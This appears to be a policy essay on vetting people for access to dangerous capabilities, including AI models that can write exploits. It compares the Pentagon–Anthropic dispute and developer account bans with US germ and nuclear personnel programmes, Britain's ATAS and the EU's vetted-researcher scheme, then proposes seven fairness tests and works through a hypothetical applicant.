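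Unequal treatment could be the best evidence, if the cases really are alike. OpenAI was among eight companies that reached new agreements with the Pentagon in May, as The Vanguard USA reported. In July OpenAI stated that its contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those limits are close to the ones Anthropic refused to drop. But the contracts may differ over who interprets the limits, which OpenAI's summary does not make clear. A company that leaves interpretation to the Pentagon poses less of the problem Michael described.

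The government's reasons shifted too. On 17 March Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic might well shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the danger of future updates, and the government eventually said that live access was not its "true concern". Lawyers often drop an argument that turns out to be factually wrong, as this one was. But the government remained worried after losing the main factual basis for its worry, so the worry probably rested on something else. The commissioners' change of reasons suggests the same in Oppenheimer's case.

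Officials' conduct is harder to explain away, because it does not fit well with a belief that Anthropic would poison its models. Hegseth had threatened to force the company to supply the military. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. RUSI notes that Trump said after the G7 summit in June that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, yet his administration was still defending the designation in November. These actions fit better with a belief that the company was a difficult supplier, which is closer to what the Washington majority accepted.

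On the public evidence, the Pentagon had a genuine reason to stop relying on Claude, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California left it free to do so. That reason cannot explain an order forbidding a military caterer to use Claude for its accounts. The government has conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to issue that part of his order. The strongest sign of retaliation is that the penalty was so large relative to the stated risk.

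These signs should not simply be added up, because one rushed decision can produce missing steps, a thin record and changing reasons, whatever the motive. A careful official acting in bad faith can also avoid them by waiting six months, following every rule and giving one reason throughout, so their absence does not prove good faith.

### Could AI developers do the same?

Developers can also refuse applicants on vague grounds without giving reasons. Anthropic relied on the First Amendment against the government, but the amendment does not restrain private companies. A developer could turn down a researcher who had embarrassed it, or a start-up that competed with it, and call the decision a security matter.

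The nearest documented cases involve powers other than vetting, such as an employer's power to dismiss staff. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner said in a podcast that June that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for comment, and that this was the alleged leak. He also said he had earlier angered managers by warning the board that the company's defences against foreign spies were inadequate. OpenAI denied that his warnings had led to his dismissal. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the document and knowing how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar ones.

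The image-generation company Midjourney closed the account of Reid Southen, a film artist, after he showed that its software could produce near-copies of film scenes. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. OpenAI said that testing rivals' models was standard practice. Because Anthropic openly gave a commercial reason, OpenAI could at least dispute it.

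None of these was a decision by a trusted access programme or the result of a background check. Misuse of such a programme would be much harder to notice, because a refused critic would get the same message as an applicant with a missing certificate. The best way to detect it would be to compare critics with similar applicants who had never criticised the developer, but only the developer has the applications.

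## Which safeguards make vetting both effective and fair?

Governments have vetted people for longer than AI companies have. Four of their systems are useful comparisons, though none concerns AI models and two work rather badly.

| | What people want access to | Who decides | Criteria | If refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select Agent Program (US) | Dangerous germs and toxins | Health or agriculture department, after an FBI check | Disqualifying facts in a statute | Appeal |
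| Human Reliability Program (US) | Nuclear weapons and bomb material | Energy Department | Judgement about health, behaviour and security record | Written reasons, then a hearing |
| Academic Technology Approval Scheme (UK) | Sensitive research subjects | Foreign Office | Risk of helping a weapons programme | Judicial review |
| Vetted researcher status (EU) | Private data of large online platforms | National regulator | Conditions in a law | Written reasons, then the courts |

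### A short list for deadly germs

Anyone in an American laboratory needs an FBI check before getting access to anthrax, ricin or a similar agent. According to an FBI overview, analysts use the person's details and fingerprints to search criminal, immigration, national security and other databases. They look only for facts that Congress has listed in a statute, such as a conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison. The list also excludes citizens of countries that the State Department considers sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents.

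In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals and turned away 18 people. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a disqualifying mental health ruling. Four of the 18 appealed and all four lost. Four appeals are too few to prove that the FBI made no mistakes. Even if each had an even chance of succeeding, all four would fail one time in 16.

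A scientist can read the list before applying, and two officials with the same records should reach the same answer. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General credited the programme with "a clear standard for access". But a person with a clean record passes, whatever they intend. Work in the registered laboratories has caused no known illness among the public since the programme began in 2003, but germ attacks were very rare before then too, so this is weak evidence that the check stops anyone.

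### What the Ivins case changed

Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In autumn 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people and sickened 17. CBS News reported that the FBI concluded Ivins alone had sent the letters. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no jury tested the evidence.

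The FBI check did not exist in 2001, but Ivins kept working with anthrax after it began. The Army gave him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters. The Army did not withdraw his access to the strain used in the attacks until November 2007, after the FBI had raided his house. Periodic reinvestigations did not become compulsory until 2009, according to CBS News.

A federal judge later authorised a panel made up mostly of psychiatrists to study his medical records. The panel found the FBI's case persuasive, as Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) reported, and concluded that his long history of mental problems should have disqualified him. Good Morning America quoted the panel's finding that the information was "readily available in the medical record" to anyone who had looked. The panel made 14 recommendations. According to The Washington Times (2011),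 these included that employers should examine medical records more thoroughly and that nobody should get a clearance without agreeing to release them.

A separate federal working group had already recommended more frequent screening, random drug tests and closer monitoring of scientists' physical and mental health, according to Rutgers NJMS. It also recommended tighter scrutiny of foreign nationals, even though the case involved an American.

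Unlike an employer, the panel knew whom to study and had a court order for his psychiatric files. An employer reading everyone's files would find many troubled people who never hurt anybody. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that the panel's members did not believe that a profile of a bioterrorist exists. Scientists who expect their employer to read their psychiatric notes may also stop seeing a psychiatrist, which would harm their health and leave the employer knowing less than before.

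### Yearly review of nuclear workers

The US Energy Department accepts that danger for people who handle nuclear weapons or large amounts of bomb material. These people already hold a high-level clearance, and eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* adds a yearly review. A supervisor assesses their behaviour, a doctor and a psychologist examine them, a manager weighs the results and a security specialist rereads their file. They also take unannounced drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and must report any treatment or medication and any worrying behaviour by a colleague.

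The criteria are much looser than those on the list for germs. They range from arrests to moodiness and end with "any unusual conduct" that tends to show someone is unreliable, so a hostile supervisor could find one that fits almost anybody.

The Energy Department partly makes up for this with procedure. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take them off nuclear duties at once. This temporary removal is not a finding that the person is unfit, and it does not by itself justify stopping their pay. The employee receives written notice within five business days. If the department then revokes their certification, it must explain why, although it can withhold parts of its report. The employee has 20 working days to request a hearing before an administrative judge who holds a clearance and can therefore see secret evidence.

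The department has the advantage at that hearing. The employee must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that the circumstances are extraordinary, and the judge must resolve any doubt against the employee. The judge also ignores any recovery since the decision. The rules set no maximum length for a temporary removal.

The reporting duty has the same flaw as the Ivins panel's advice, because an employee who admits to depression may lose nuclear duties while one who hides it keeps them. Outsiders cannot measure how often this happens because the rules don't require a public count of removals or mistakes. Such an intrusive review is easier to justify for the few people at an AI company who can copy model weights than for its whole staff.

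### Britain's delays

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme vets foreigners before they study or do research in certain subjects. The University of Oxford's *The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* explains that the scheme aims to keep knowledge out of programmes for advanced conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction. Citizens of the European Union, the United States and several other countries are exempt. Nationality therefore determines who is checked, but Chinese and Indian applicants can still pass, so the scheme is much milder than a ban.

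The list of subjects is long. Times Higher Education's *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays* found gem studies, dentistry and marine conservation on it, and quoted a professor who thought it "rather arbitrary" that computer science was covered and statistics was not. The Foreign Office received 19,300 applications in 2017 and more than 49,000 in 2022. The need to find experts who can judge whether a project in, say, genetics has a military use has added to the delays.

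In December 2022 a minister told Parliament that only 824 of the 49,000 applications, under 2 per cent, were still undecided after the target time (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2022)). But in a survey of 1,450 students and staff by the Russell Group, which represents leading universities, just over half of students had waited longer than the 30 working days in the guidelines, and the average wait was 53 (Times Higher Education's *PhD students ‘shunning UK over tardy security checks’*).

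People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer the survey. Even so, both figures could be right, because the minister counted only late applications still open on one day, not those that officials had already decided late. An earlier answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth &amp; Development Office* (2022), put the oldest open application at 324 days.

Some fully funded doctoral students went to other countries instead. The Russell Group's *ATAS vetting scheme delays deterring talent and putting research projects at risk* (2023) adds that companies had withdrawn investment from stalled projects. A refused applicant can seek judicial review, but the place on the course may be gone by then. The ministers' answers covered applications and delays, not refusals, so they don't show how many people the scheme keeps out or whether it keeps out the right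 ones.

Much of this looks fixable without weakening the check. The Russell Group's *Briefing* proposes a clearer form, better guidance to prevent duplicate applications and errors, and enough staff to meet the targets.

### Europe's vetted researchers

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets "vetted researchers" obtain private data from the largest online platforms to study risks such as election manipulation. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator, not the platform, decides whether to approve a request. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives the regulator 80 working days to approve the request or explain why not. The regulator can take longer in justified cases, for instance if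 sharing the data might endanger the EU's security, but it must give the applicant a reason and a new date.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own refusal, one of the first. They and a colleague applied for TikTok data about Romania's 2024 presidential election on the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator refused them within its deadline, on five of seven grounds. Although they worked full time at Dutch universities, they had failed to prove that they were researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

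Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and think a heavy burden of proof is right for such sensitive data. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. An applicant without a university has no such staff to consult. Goanta and Iamnitchi do at least know what to correct. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by May 2026 and were still assessing them, so it is too early to judge the scheme by its results.

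The same law leaves platforms to vet requests for data that is already public. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that X accepted only 4.7 per cent of requests. Some refused applicants may have been ineligible. But the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers, and in February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one organisation access before Hungary's elections.

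X had demanded proof that applicants could use the data only to study the risks named in the law. *Digital Services Act*, an article from the German outlet Netzpolitik, reports the Commission's answer that applicants don't have to prove the data could serve no other purpose. The Commission also treated a wait of more than two months as an undue delay, and rejected attempts to make access depend on belonging to an institution or being in the EU.

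In July, X promised to rebuild its vetting so that eligible researchers are not "excluded in error". Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, points out that outsiders can check whether X has kept this promise only by applying and seeing what happens. X's case is the clearest warning here for AI developers, because X was judging people whose research might embarrass it.

### Seven tests

A vetting scheme should examine people more closely when the access is more dangerous. Yearly psychological interviews make sense for someone who can touch a warhead, but not for a gemology student. The drawback is that somebody has to rate each kind of access and keep the ratings up to date, as the SenL levels in the SL5 draft require.

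The vetting body should publish its criteria. Ineligible people then know not to apply, and an official who wants to exclude a critic will find it harder to invent a reason. The drawback is that attackers can read the criteria too.

Vetters should assess each applicant individually. Nationality might affect how closely they examine an applicant, as it does in Britain, but it should not determine the outcome. Individual assessment takes expert time, and a shortage of experts has caused delays in Britain.

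An institution that refuses someone should give its reasons, as far as secrecy allows. Goanta and Iamnitchi can now translate their documents. Writing reasons takes staff time, though, and one careless sentence can expose a source.

Someone other than the first decision-maker should be able to review a refusal. The administrative judge in the nuclear programme works for the same department as the manager who made the decision, but does not report to that manager. Having a reviewer costs money, and the reviewer needs to be allowed to see the evidence and overturn the decision.

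Decisions need deadlines, because a student can lose her place through a late approval as well as a refusal. Under the European rule, a regulator that misses a deadline must give a reason and set a new date. This is a sensible compromise between automatic refusal, which would penalise applicants for the institution's backlog, and automatic approval, which could let a spy through. However, a slow regulator could extend the deadline repeatedly.

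The institution should count its refusals and errors by group. Refusal rates alone don't show whether vetting is fair, since one group may contain more unsuitable applicants. To look for errors, the institution should give a second reviewer a sample of old files without names, nationalities or the original decisions. If the reviewer would have approved 12 of 60 refused applicants from one region but only two of 60 from another, the institution should find out why. It would have to hold sensitive data to do this, and very small totals could identify individuals.

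### One applicant

Linh is a hypothetical self-employed security researcher in Vietnam, which has no alliance with the United States. For eight years she has reported flaws in hospital software, and the makers have publicly credited her with finding 30 of them. She asks an American AI developer for access to a model that can write exploits, so that she can prove the flaws she reports. Two years ago she did some work for a state-owned telephone company.

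The American list for germs would not bar her on these facts. She would fail the European conditions for private platform data because she belongs to no research organisation, but the Commission would not let a platform refuse her public data for that reason. A developer that reserves exploit writing for organisations, as Anthropic does, would also refuse her. Publishing that rule saves her time, but the rule excludes her without any finding about her conduct.

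A fairer rule would state its aim, presumably supervision and secure devices, and let her meet it another way. She could work on a machine hosted by the developer that logs everything she does and has no connection to live websites.

An individual assessment could start with the 30 flaws she is credited with finding. The software makers are outside Vietnam, so the reviewer can telephone them without relying on Vietnamese records. The reviewer should then ask what she did for the telephone company and request the contract. If the answer is unsatisfactory, a useful reason for refusal would be "we could not rule out that a state-owned client directs your work". She could reply with evidence that the job had ended and offer to disclose new clients. A second person would read her reply and decide within, say, ten working days. Her case would also go into the count for her region.

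Suppose the reviewer still puts the chance of misuse at one in 200, or 0.5 per cent. By the earlier calculation, a developer should refuse access if that chance exceeds *C* / (*C* + *H*), where *C* is the loss from refusing a harmless person and *H* is the harm from misuse. If *H* is 1,000 times *C*, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent, so the developer should refuse her. If the hosted machine prevents 95 per cent of the harm, *H* falls to 50 times *C* and the threshold rises to about 2 per cent, so the developer should let her in.

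### Securing the asset instead of judging the person

The developer in this example changed its answer without learning more about Linh. Limiting what a person can do is often easier than finding out what they intend, and the limits can apply equally to citizens and foreigners.

Under the Energy Department's nuclear rules, a manager who wants to add a job to the vetting programme must first consider whether stricter physical or administrative controls would make the personal review unnecessary, and adopt those controls if practicable. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* similarly allows a visitor who will never be able to reach a germ or toxin to skip the FBI check if an approved person escorts them. European regulators can require researchers to use a secure processing environment, a computer system that gives each researcher a separate login, limits copying and records who looked at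 what.

Such controls might have been more effective against Ivins than a psychiatric file. The FBI's case included the nights he had spent alone in the laboratory shortly before the letters were mailed. Requiring two people to be present would have made secret work there harder for anyone. AI companies can protect a model's weights in a similar way, by letting researchers run experiments on the model through a system that never releases the weights.

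However, somebody has to administer that system, and two custodians who share the authority could still collude. The company also cannot restrict access to what its researchers remember.

The approach works worst when the user needs to take away the dangerous thing itself. Linh's exploit is text, so if she can read it to prove a flaw to a hospital supplier, she can also copy it by hand and sell it. The hosted machine would stop her attacking a live website during the session, but not afterwards. A developer could instead send the exploit straight to the supplier without showing it to her. That would protect it better, but she couldn't check or improve it.

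Living germs are also hard to secure because a scientist can grow a new stock from a trace so small that nobody would notice it was gone, and even routine stock checks cause false alarms. Of the nine losses the Select Agent Program reported to the FBI in 2024, eight resulted from poor record keeping. So people who work directly with these germs need vetting as well as supervision, as do people who can take away a working exploit or a design for a toxin.

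### Objections

Security officials can fairly object that an appeal may reveal a source. A reviewer with a clearance, like the judge in the nuclear programme, could examine a secret report about Linh without showing it to her, and a special advocate could argue her side. Few AI developers can appoint such people, and a government may refuse to share its evidence with them. In that case, the developer could offer her more limited access. Some innocent people would still lose their appeals without learning why, so the developer should at least publish how often it withholds its reasons.

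Another objection is that attackers will game published criteria, but how easily they can do so depends on the criteria. The criteria for access to dangerous germs have been public for over twenty years, and an applicant can't hide a conviction by lying on the form because the FBI also checks court records. Attackers can obtain a business registration cheaply, but they can't quickly build an eight-year record of credited flaw reports. A developer can publish such requirements and keep secret how it detects forged documents or linked accounts. A patient state could still use the published criteria to prepare its agents, as Cuba might have done with Kendall Myers, so monitoring should always continue after someone meets the criteria.

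Small developers may be unable to provide all these safeguards. Suppose a company refuses 100 of its 1,000 applicants a year. If half of those refused ask for a review and each review takes four hours, the reviews take 200 hours, or about a tenth of one employee's year. A company that trains frontier models can pay for that. A firm of ten people may manage the hours too, but everyone who could do the review may have taken part in the original decision.

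Several small developers could share a reviewer, who could also verify an applicant's identity and work history once for all of them. Researchers like Linh would then not have to prove the same facts repeatedly. But sharing a reviewer could create a bottleneck like the one Goanta and Iamnitchi fear in Ireland, whose regulator handles most of the large platforms. And if the shared reviewer made the decisions, one mistake could shut a researcher out of every participating developer's models. A safer arrangement would be for the shared body to check facts and hear appeals, and for each developer to make its own first decision.
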